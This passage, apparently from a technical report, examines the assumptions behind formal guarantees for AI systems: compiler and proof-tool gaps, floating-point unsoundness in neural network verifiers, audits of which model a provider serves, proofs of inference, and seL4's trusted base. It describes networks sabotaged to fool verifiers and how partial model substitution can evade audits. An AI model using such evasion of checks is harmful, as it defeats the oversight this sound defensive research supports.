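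These examples are less damaging to hax than the title suggests. The overflow happens only if other code calls the function with inputs that its stated conditions forbid. A reviewer who looked for added assumptions could find the false one. The rotation program was correct, and the complaint is that F\* would also accept a version with the wrong rotations, at least if the specification didn't mention them. But these points offer little reassurance if the person or AI that writes the program also writes the assumptions and nobody reviews them.

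The other two programs concern a type of loop that runs until a condition changes. If the programmer doesn't supply a quantity that shrinks with each repetition, hax uses the constant 0. The proof must then show that 0 is less than 0, which is impossible, so F\* can't establish anything useful about what the loop does. Both programs failed the full check, though Symbolic Software attributes this to an unrelated limitation of F\*. In its experience, projects often get around such failures by accepting the module without a full check.

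Cryspen's documentation supports part of this criticism but also shows that the fault can be detected. A tutorial on the page for *hax 0.4* (2026) works through the same problem in Lean, where the impossible goal appears as an error and the programmer has to supply a better quantity, so the danger is mainly in projects that skip this check.

Bhargavan's February post, published two months before Kobeissi's paper, listed hax, F\* and the Rust compiler as things that libcrux's users have to trust. Later in 2026, hax 0.4 began translating Rust into Lean with Aeneas, a separate tool that starts from a later stage of the Rust compiler's work. Symbolic Software had recommended this as the way to fix two of the deeper problems. The F\* translation still uses the old method. Cryspen's announcement doesn't mention Kobeissi's paper.

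### Timing and secrecy

Even a correct compiler can remove properties that a program needs. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of a secret key is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker who times it may be able to work out the key. Cryptographers therefore write code that takes the same steps whatever the key is. A compiler may replace that code with a faster version that gives the same result but includes a step that depends on the key.

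This doesn't contradict a theorem like CompCert's, because the behaviour B doesn't include running time. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has this problem. Cryspen tries to reduce it through careful coding, but has no proof that the compiled program doesn't leak secrets through its running time.

A compiler's correctness theorem can also leave out cryptographic security. Cryptographic guarantees concern the probability that an attacker wins, so they involve programs that make random choices. Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code, has a compiler proved correct in Rocq, but that proof didn't cover programs that make random choices or run forever. *The Jasmin Compiler Preserves Cryptographic Security* (2025) proves that 25 of the compiler's 30 passes preserve cryptographic security. Users still have to trust that the other five do.

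### Compilers for neural networks

A neural network also goes through translations before it runs. Engineers usually describe it in a framework such as PyTorch. A model compiler can then merge and reorder its operations and generate small programs for graphics processors, called kernels (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). The processor's own compiler translates these again. The commonly used tools have no correctness proof like CompCert's.

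How much this matters depends on the guarantee. The PocketFlow proof covers whatever actions the AI proposes, so a faulty model compiler can't invalidate it. A proof that a network is robust is much more vulnerable to compiler errors because it concerns the network as a mathematical function. If the compiler changes that function, the proof no longer applies to the network being run.

CompCert's theorem would be hard to carry over, because it requires exactly the same behaviour before and after compilation. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ slightly, and model compilers may reorder additions to save time. A more realistic requirement is that the outputs stay close:

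for every input x, |S(x) − T(x)| ≤ δ

Small differences can add up over several passes. If each of ten passes may change the output by δ, the final result may be off by 10δ. No such error builds up if every pass preserves behaviour exactly. The Csmith results help little here because neural networks mostly compute with floating-point numbers, which Csmith left out.

AI may make verified compilers much easier to build. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* describes a compiler that its developers built with Lean and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The same approach might help with compilers for neural networks, though Axon isn't one. In a notice of the paper, Levine (2026) found the claim that AI-written proofs remove the need for testing "a wee bit aggressive". CompCert's history supports Levine, because random testing found wrong-code bugs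 in the parts of that compiler its proof didn't cover.

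## The deployed weights and their arithmetic

A proof about a neural network covers one mathematical function, with one set of weights and exact arithmetic. Computers round their calculations, so the deployed network can give a different output from that function even with the same weights. Its weights can also differ from those in the proof if someone has compressed, retrained or replaced the network since.

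### Rounding and the order of addition

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed network. The theoretical network is the function f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ is the list of weights and all arithmetic is exact. The deployed network is r(x; θ, E), where E is the computing environment. E includes the number format, the hardware, the software libraries and the order of additions. If the environment can vary from one run to the next, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that could occur.

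The order of addition matters because of rounding. Double precision, a standard 64-bit number format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but a computer can get either of two answers:

- If it works from left to right, it can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0.
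- If it subtracts first, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

The result of a calculation also depends on the number format. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which keeps fewer digits.

A network's output comes from many long sums, which graphics processors split into parts and add in parallel. The order of addition can change with the hardware, the library or the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). A change in order usually affects only the last few digits of the result.

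A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so small differences can grow. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the results change with the batch and the order of addition, and that a single changed token changes everything after it. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing between two runs, about 63% of 1,000-token replies would differ.

### Sound for the theory, unsound in use

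Take a robustness proof for a small region D of inputs, and suppose we rewrite the network's output so that it is at least 0 exactly when the label stays the same. The theorem about the theoretical network is then:

for every x in D, f(x; θ) ≥ 0

The theorem that users need is about the deployed network:

for every x in D that E can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0

Many verifiers use interval bounds. At each step, the verifier calculates a lower bound, which it rounds down, and an upper bound, which it rounds up. Szász and colleagues proved that the final interval always contains the exact value. But they also proved that, in any environment that allows every order of addition, the interval can miss a value that the deployed network produces.

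In the sum above, for example, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval [0, 0], then adds 1 to get [1, 1]. This interval contains the exact answer, 1, but not the 0 that a computer working from left to right will output. A verifier that also worked from left to right would get [0, 2], which contains both results.

A verifier could therefore cover every possible result if it knew which orders gave the smallest and largest sums, but these orders are hard to find. Szász and colleagues proved that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and they suspect that no efficient method exists. Verifiers that also track how values depend on one another have the same weakness.

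To test this, they built special versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Some were sensitive to the number format, and one of these classified 98.11% of test images correctly in a 64-bit environment but 0.11% in a 32-bit one. Others were sensitive to the order of addition, and the accuracy of two of them moved between the same two figures when the library, processor or batch size changed.

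Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the fault in the network that was sensitive to the number format and in the hardest of the three that were sensitive to order. Six also missed it in the second hardest. The other four caught it there, apparently by luck, since their method doesn't guarantee that they would. All ten caught it in the easiest.

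These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show that an ordinary network would fail so badly. The hardest one also behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. The danger is greatest when the weights come from someone untrustworthy who knows where the network will run. But ordinary networks aren't completely safe either. Szász and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of operations alone produced wrong labels for some inputs.

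A margin can protect a network that wasn't built to fool the verifier. If the deployed output never differs from the exact one by more than δ, and the verifier proves that f(x; θ) ≥ δ throughout the region, then the deployed output can't fall below 0. This argument still requires establishing δ for the environment where the network actually runs.

### Repairs for the arithmetic gap

Szász and colleagues state when interval bounds are sound for a deployed network, though they don't offer a new verifier. The deployment environment has to be deterministic, and the verifier has to follow that environment's exact order of operations, number format and rounding rules. This is demanding because such a proof applies to one particular setup, and a routine library update could invalidate it.

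They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as a thousandth, and its rounding errors have a known limit. Adding whole numbers also gives the same total in any order, provided the total doesn't become too large for the format.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) concerns robustness proofs for networks as computers actually run them. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in Lean, treats floating-point behaviour as an explicit boundary of what a proof covers. It also warns that verifiers usually examine an exported copy of a network, so engineers can prove a property of one version of the network and deploy another.

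The annual competition for network verifiers has also had to deal with rounding. When one tool reports that a property holds and another reports that it fails, the second has to produce an input that violates the property. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct.

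In 2026 the organisers ran every input submitted as a counterexample through one fixed version of the reference software. An input counted as refuting another tool's proof only if its output broke the property exactly. If the output was within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the input got its points, but the other tool lost none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so a borderline case might come out differently on another system.

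### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Arithmetic can go wrong without any attacker. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, but a change on 29 August raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
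- A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A change to the code that selects tokens triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPU processors.

The compiler bug involved the same kind of mismatch that Szász and colleagues studied. The model calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped entirely.

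An earlier workaround had also hidden a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. When engineers removed the workaround, the method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

The bug was hard to find because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the problems users reported. According to the company's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), it announced only on 12 September that the second issue it was tracking also affected Opus 3. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one commenter's complaint that the test for the compiler bug printed its results without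 checking them.

Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone, so a check that the servers held the right weights would probably have passed throughout. It would probably have missed a later problem too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to the coding tool Claude Code in March and April 2026 led to six weeks of complaints, although the underlying weights had not changed. One change altered how much reasoning effort the model used. A guarantee about how an assistant behaves therefore has to cover its settings as well as its weights.

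### Quantization, fine-tuning and silent updates

If the weights change from θ to θ′, a proof about f(x; θ) no longer applies. Companies change weights for ordinary reasons. For example, they quantize a network, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values.

Quantization can invalidate a proof. Suppose a network calculates the score 0.32a − 0.28b, and someone proves that the score is positive when a and b are both 1. The proof is correct, because the score is 0.04. Rounding the weights to the nearest tenth changes each by only 0.02, but the score becomes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which is not positive.

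Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new data, also changes the weights. A proof about the network's behavior on one subject may no longer hold after fine-tuning on another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama model from Meta on computer code. After only 42 training steps, they could detect the change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

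A provider can replace a model's weights and keep its name, so users may not know about the change. In summer 2024, only two of the nine providers in Gao and colleagues' study disclosed any optimisation that altered the model's outputs.

The straightforward remedy is to verify the network again after every change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that researchers have extended verification to quantized networks. Verifying again is practical only if the network is small enough to verify in the first place.

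### Tests of which model a provider serves

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Llama models serve the weights that Meta published. They sent the same prompts to a provider and to their own copy of the model, then compared the two sets of replies with a statistical test that measures how often replies have the same character in the same position. If the provider's replies resemble one another more than they resemble the replies from the researchers' copy, the two models probably differ.

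In trials with known changes, such as quantization and watermarking, the test usually detected the change with about ten replies per prompt. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, so in the real audit a provider could pass by matching either. Even so, 11 of the 31 services differed from Meta's weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would.

This doesn't show that 11 services were cheating, because a mistake in the sampling settings would also change the replies. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded the provider Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this and said they had not shared the work with any provider before publication.

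*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used a cheaper test. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each is biased in its own way, so a model's answers to repeated requests for a random number between 1 and 100 help to identify it. Bruckner asked 165 models such questions in four languages, for about $34 in total. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the answers differed enough to seem to come from different models.

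The full test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. The share of its alarms that are false depends on how common cheating is. If 5% of providers served the wrong model, about 60% of alarms would be false, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove substitution.

A provider could make detection harder by replacing the model only some of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many queries an auditor needs. Suppose a cheaper model answers a fraction ε of the queries, and each of its answers gives it away with probability q. The chance that m queries all fail to reveal it is:

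(1 − εq)ᵐ ≈ e^(−εqm)

To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries. With ε at 10%, q at 20% and δ at 5%, that is 150 queries. But q can be much smaller. Whether an auditor can recognise a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model depends on the model and the question.

Honest providers also use different settings, which makes the auditor's job harder. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that other tests, if they have to tolerate the same honest variation as its own method, have no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests. Even without this variation, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some unofficial resellers' versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones, but it warns that passing its test does not certify faithful serving. The test covers only the samples that the auditor collected.

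### Hashes, attestation and re-execution

Statistical tests can't tie a proof to the exact weights behind a particular reply. Four other methods come closer:

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A file contains the verified weights | Negligible | The server loaded that file and ran it correctly |
| Attestation | A protected machine is running particular code | Special hardware | The hardware, its maker and the approved code |
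| Re-execution | Another run gives the same or nearly the same result | About one more run per reply checked | Whoever repeats the run, and any tolerance for rounding |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | The reply follows from committed weights by an exact calculation | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original computation | The cryptography, the checking program and the match between that calculation and the verified network |

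A hash is the simplest way to check that the weights are the ones that were verified. The people who verified a network publish the hash of its weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can check it against the hash. A customer who only receives text has no file to check, and even the provider's engineers can't tell from the hash how the server uses the weights.

With attestation, the hardware signs a certificate that identifies the code it is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that an auditor can compare the certificate with published fingerprints of the source code. Public logs keep the certificates, so people can later check what ran on a given day. Several smaller providers already offer attestation, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing it.

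Attestation covers the weights only if the approved code checks their hash before loading them. It also can't show that the approved code is correct. If engineers had approved the version of Claude's serving software with the compiler bug, the certificates would have been valid and the answers would still have been wrong. Trusting a certificate also requires trusting the hardware that signs it.

Re-execution needs no special hardware, but it needs an honest party who has the weights. It works best if the calculation gives the same result every time, and floating-point arithmetic often doesn't. Solberg describes an approximate alternative: the provider records features of the network's internal values, and somebody with the model checks whether they are close enough. The tolerance has to allow for rounding differences, so a small enough change to the network could also pass.

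### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a reply came from particular weights. First it publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights W. For a prompt x and a random seed r, it then sends the reply y with a proof that:

y = F(W, x, r)

F is the exact calculation the network is supposed to perform. Anyone can check the proof without the weights and without trusting the provider or its hardware.

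These proofs were extremely expensive until recently. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical for production, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A year later, two new systems had reduced the cost substantially. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg published Sable the same month. The figures below come from Solberg and from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*:

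| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
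| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | Every token, the random sampling and the end of the reply |

The two cost ratios aren't directly comparable, because Sable's baseline is Solberg's own integer version of the model. Solberg is also comparing Sable with a rival system, FlashProve, but does credit it with smaller proofs and with handling a much larger model. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, which is affordable for occasional audits but probably too much for every reply from a popular service.

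By default, FlashProve confirms that one token is the most probable continuation of the text before it. It doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers these cases, but each of its proofs reveals some information about the calculation. After about 20,000 proofs, secret weights would leak, so Solberg recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

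Faster methods prove less of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the whole calculation of a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds of proving time for an older system. Its proof contains the values along a path through the network and the weights they depend on, so it is a spot check, whereas FlashProve and Sable prove the entire calculation.

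Both larger systems replace floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. This changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable next token as the 16-bit original only 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama disagrees with the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on test scores is much smaller. Solberg found it was less than two percentage points for two newer Qwen models on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

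A proof of inference doesn't show what the original network would have answered, and a safety proof about the original network doesn't automatically cover the integer version. Verifying the integer version itself would largely remove the problem Szász and colleagues found, because every correct computer gets the same result from integer arithmetic.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to avoid the replacement by proving replies from models in the number formats that companies already use. This work is at an earlier stage. Proving a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of processor time, and part of the argument that the proof keeps the weights secret is unfinished.

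These systems have a trusted base of their own. Solberg's security argument treats a real hash function as an ideal random one, an assumption that has failed for some other proof systems. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. Somebody also has to confirm that the provider committed to the weights that were verified. Anyone can do this for an open model by recalculating Sable's commitment from the published file, but if the weights are secret, someone with access has to do it.

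### How large a network verifiers can handle

A proof that a reply came from particular weights adds to safety only if we know something about those weights. Large networks are still hard to verify. In the most common kind, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network with just 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) combinations of these two cases.

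Verifiers avoid trying them all. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, first calculates bounds on every unit at once. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a unit's input is positive and one where it is negative, and tries again. Graphics processors make this fast, but the number of cases can still become unmanageable.

The 13 tools in the competition worked on networks of very different sizes, including the small ACAS Xu networks and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The benchmarks also include a vision transformer, which uses the same basic design as a language model but classifies images. The organisers allow at most six hours for all the problems in one benchmark, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem gets no points for it.

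The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as the size of the network. Proving something about tiny changes to one image is much easier than proving it about every image a camera might take. Most proofs about large classifiers show robustness, so they cover only tiny changes. Researchers have also extended the methods to object detection.

VNN-LIB 2.0 extends the competition's specification language to properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. For example, it can express the property that a quantized network always gives nearly the same output as the original. The new version also has a formal grammar. Previously, each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted.

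The verifier is part of the trusted base too, and the competition can expose only some of its mistakes. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Large language models are far beyond these benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick has almost 3,000 times as many weights as VGG16, and the properties people most want from it, such as honesty, still lack an accepted formal statement. FlashProve can therefore prove that a reply came from a particular version of Llama 4 Maverick, but not that the reply is safe.

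## The lowest software layer and the hardware: what seL4 assumes

An operating system controls the memory that holds the programs that check an AI agent's actions and the weights that a proof is about. Its core, the kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker), has unrestricted access to the hardware. A fault in the kernel can alter any software that runs above it, so every guarantee about that software depends on the kernel.

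seL4 is a very small kernel. It shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, while device drivers and file systems run on top of it as ordinary programs. That leaves about 10,000 lines of verified C code, few enough for a team to have proved that the code does what its specification requires.

### Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness means the C code behaves as the specification describes and does nothing else. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved this in two steps, using an abstract specification, A, and a more detailed one, E, which contains the data structures and algorithms. They proved that E refines A and that the C program refines E, so the C program also refines A.

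The proof places no restrictions on what programs running on seL4 do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or make it loop forever.

Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation. Confidentiality means that it can't learn information without authorisation. Suppose that a program S has no permission to receive anything from a program T. Take two runs of the system that differ only in T's secrets and in what T does. Confidentiality then requires, roughly:

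observations of S in run 1 = observations of S in run 2

The strength of this theorem depends on what counts as an observation. In the seL4 proof, observations include the contents of memory and registers, but not how long operations take.

### The published assumptions

Klein and colleagues left parts of the kernel out of the proof because they had limited resources, and noted that other projects had already verified similar code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to accept without proof.

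The proof's first assumption is that seL4's assembly code is correct. C can't express some of a kernel's work, such as saving a program's registers when another program takes over, so seL4 does this in about 340 lines of assembly on Arm processors and a similar amount on others. In some cases the proof assumes very little. For example, Klein and colleagues assume only that one function, which reads the cause of a memory fault and is basically a single instruction, leaves memory unchanged. People check the assembly by reading it carefully and testing it.

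The proof also assumes that seL4 correctly manages the caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and a store of recent translations from program addresses to physical addresses. The kernel has to clear out-of-date entries from both at the right moments, or the processor may use old data. These effects are invisible at the level of C, so the developers rely on manual review and on tests, which are fairly dense in this area according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

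About 1,200 lines of boot code run before the kernel reaches the state where the proof begins. The team once proved an earlier version of this code correct down to a precise, executable specification, but the current proofs leave it out, and people review it by hand.

Address translation causes a subtler problem because it affects the kernel's own access to memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the team identified the conditions the kernel must meet and proved that it meets them. But the proof checker can't detect any condition the team missed.

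Direct memory access (DMA) allows devices such as network cards and disks to read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or hostile device could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, so in practice somebody has to verify their drivers. Many computers have a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists it among the features that no verified configuration takes into account. The proof's assumption is especially hard to meet on AI servers, because their graphics processors depend on DMA.

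seL4's proofs also assume that the hardware works as its formal description predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. Even a careful description can differ from real chips. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examined a roughly 7,000-line formal description of Arm processors. Arm's manual leaves some results unknown, so a real processor may return a different value each time, but the formal description always returns the same one. Someone could therefore use the description to prove that an instruction always gives the same result, which would be false of real processors. Murray and van Oorschot think the difference is harmless for the isolation proofs that used this description, but it took close reading to find.

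### Faults in the assumed parts

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, even in verified configurations. The Foundation promotes seL4, so it has an interest in the first claim, but it also publishes its failures in detail.

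In November 2012 the seL4 team completed the confidentiality proof and warned that it would not cover any hardware state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found a leak through such state. The processor kept a record of certain memory operations, which the formal model of the hardware did not include. seL4 didn't clear this record when switching between programs, so one program could signal to another through it. The team then used a more detailed description of the processor to search for similar state by proof.

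The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published on 22 July, describes a similar fault. The kernel mishandled a register when switching between programs on Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which supports virtual machines. One program's value could leak to another program or overwrite that program's value. On 64-bit Arm, every version since 9.0.0, released in 2018, had the fault. It affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that this switching works.

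The same release fixed a more serious fault in cache management on 32-bit Arm. A program with the right permissions could crash the whole system by calling the kernel to clear cached data for memory that was no longer accessible. All earlier versions had this fault, again including verified configurations. The Foundation rated it critical, although the two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't give their components the permissions needed to trigger it.

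Neither fault contradicts the proofs. Klein and colleagues had proved that the kernel can't crash if its assumptions hold, and cache management was one of those assumptions. But a crash affects users the same way whether or not the proofs cover its cause.

After these discoveries, the developers audited the code the proofs don't cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 fixed further problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. A short list of assumptions makes such an audit practical because reviewers can concentrate on a few thousand lines.

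### Verified configurations and verified systems

People who download seL4 do not necessarily get a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular combinations of processor, circuit board and settings. The table shows the best-covered configuration for each main type of processor, combining the Foundation's list with news from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification:

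| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved in August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, except for an optional faster route for common messages | Not listed | Not listed |

Which proofs apply depends on seL4's settings as much as on the processor. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the first functional correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality version, which lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. That proof is for RISC-V, and work on the 64-bit Arm version was continuing. Work on these proofs revealed some of the faults fixed in July.

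Verified and unverified configurations can differ greatly. The July release also fixed a fault that let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. The fault affected only an unverified x86 configuration.

Verifying a kernel doesn't verify the system built on it. Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, stresses in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that seL4 enforces whatever permissions it receives. If the designer gives an untrusted program access to a secret, the kernel will correctly let that program read it. Andronick therefore recommends dividing a system into isolated components and verifying the critical ones.

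Even then, connecting the proofs is difficult. Programs rely on the kernel's manual, which explains in English what each request to the kernel does. Researchers verified the main loop of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, by assuming that the kernel's responses match certain formal statements:

if condition P holds before the request, then condition Q holds when it returns

Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved these statements about seL4. The existing proof shows that the C code matches the abstract specification, but not that the specification matches what programmers would expect from the manual. A similar gap prevented seL4's proof from being connected to CompCert's, because the two used different descriptions of C.

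Requests that wait on another program are the hardest to verify. A program may ask for a signal and then sleep until another program sends one. Meanwhile, the kernel may handle any number of unrelated requests, and the proof has to show that none of them disturbs what the sleeping program relies on. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had dealt with such a request. By July 2026, the proofs for some initial examples were almost complete.

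### How assumptions restrict deployment

Some assumptions describe the world, while others require people to use the system in a certain way. Murray and van Oorschot give an example of the second kind from seL4's confidentiality proof, which assumes that devices can't interrupt the processor. Normally a network card interrupts the processor when data arrives. With interrupts off, its driver has to keep checking the card for new data, which wastes processor time.

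The restriction makes sense if programs must not communicate at all, because interrupts could carry information between them. For designers who care only about isolating memory, a weaker theorem that allowed interrupts would probably be enough, but nobody had proved one. If they turn interrupts on, the existing theorem does not apply, so it does not guarantee even memory isolation.

Murray and van Oorschot compare the changes to a system that a proof needs with the changes that stop real attacks, which ideally would be the same. A proof may require changes that reduce performance without stopping any attack, and it may succeed without changes that would stop one. A change made for a proof can also create a weakness that the proof doesn't model. For instance, seL4's scheduler for isolated groups of programs made the confidentiality proof possible, but it may have introduced new ways to leak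 information through timing.

They give several examples of proofs that exposed real flaws, and they don't conclude that proofs are useless. They argue that the restrictions burden users whether or not the assumptions hold. The criticism is fair, but a team can sometimes relax a restriction later. Until 2026 the confidentiality proof required a fixed timetable, built into the kernel, that gave each isolated group the same slices of time for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft has since proved a version that can switch between several timetables, so a system can use long slices while it starts up and short ones afterwards.

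### Spectre, Meltdown and time

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit how modern processors save time. A processor often guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may remain in the cache. Data in the cache loads faster, so another program can work out what the processor fetched by timing its own memory accesses. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on affected processors, while Spectre made other programs leak their own data.

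Murray and van Oorschot use a two-line program to show how this affects a proof. The program reads item i of a list only if i is less than the list's length, but the processor may fetch something beyond the end of the list before it has finished comparing i with the length. A formal model of the cache that omits this early fetch might show that the program can fetch only data from the list, and before 2018 that proof would have seemed convincing.

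seL4's proofs remained valid because they had never covered timing. The Foundation says openly that its model of the hardware leaves out some ways in which information can leak. The software still needed repairs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences for x86 processors in April. One of them separates the kernel's memory from the memory of ordinary programs more strictly.

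Repairs for individual attacks leave other timing leaks open. Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and others in the seL4 group therefore proposed a general defence called time protection. Suppose again that T must not send anything to S, and that they take turns on one processor. Sison describes three measures:

1. **Partition the large caches.** The kernel gives T and S separate parts of the caches outside the processor core, so neither can affect the other's data there.
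2. **Flush everything inside the core.** The small caches and the stores of past guesses can't be divided, so the kernel resets them before S runs.
3. **Wait until a fixed time.** Flushing may take longer after T has been busy, which would itself give S information. The kernel therefore always starts S at time t₀ + W, where t₀ is when the switch began and W is at least the longest time a switch can take.

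The measures worked in experiments as far as the hardware allowed. But Ge found that the x86 processor and both Arm processors in the study lacked instructions to flush many parts of the core, so the measures could not close some leaks. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* concludes that present hardware can't provide complete protection and that software developers need a new agreement with chip makers about what a processor must provide.

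Researchers at ETH Zürich have built the missing features into an open RISC-V design. One new instruction flushes the whole core and then waits until a set time. The design also has a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately. These features also make proofs easier. Without a flush instruction, the kernel has to push out old data by loading new data, and proving that this works would require knowing the chip maker's exact rules for what the cache discards.

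### Time protection in 2026

The theorem now needs a definition of what S can observe that includes the effects of caches and other hidden state. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* gave such a definition and proved the property in Isabelle/HOL for a generic model of an operating system. Proving it for seL4 itself has taken much longer. The work stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025.

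The first plan was to have seL4's abstract specification record every memory address the kernel touched, and then prove that those addresses belonged to the right program. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on certain operations changing nothing, because those operations now changed the record. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a talk from September, reports that more than 685 proof steps were still broken after the team had repaired others, with an unknown number to come at lower levels.

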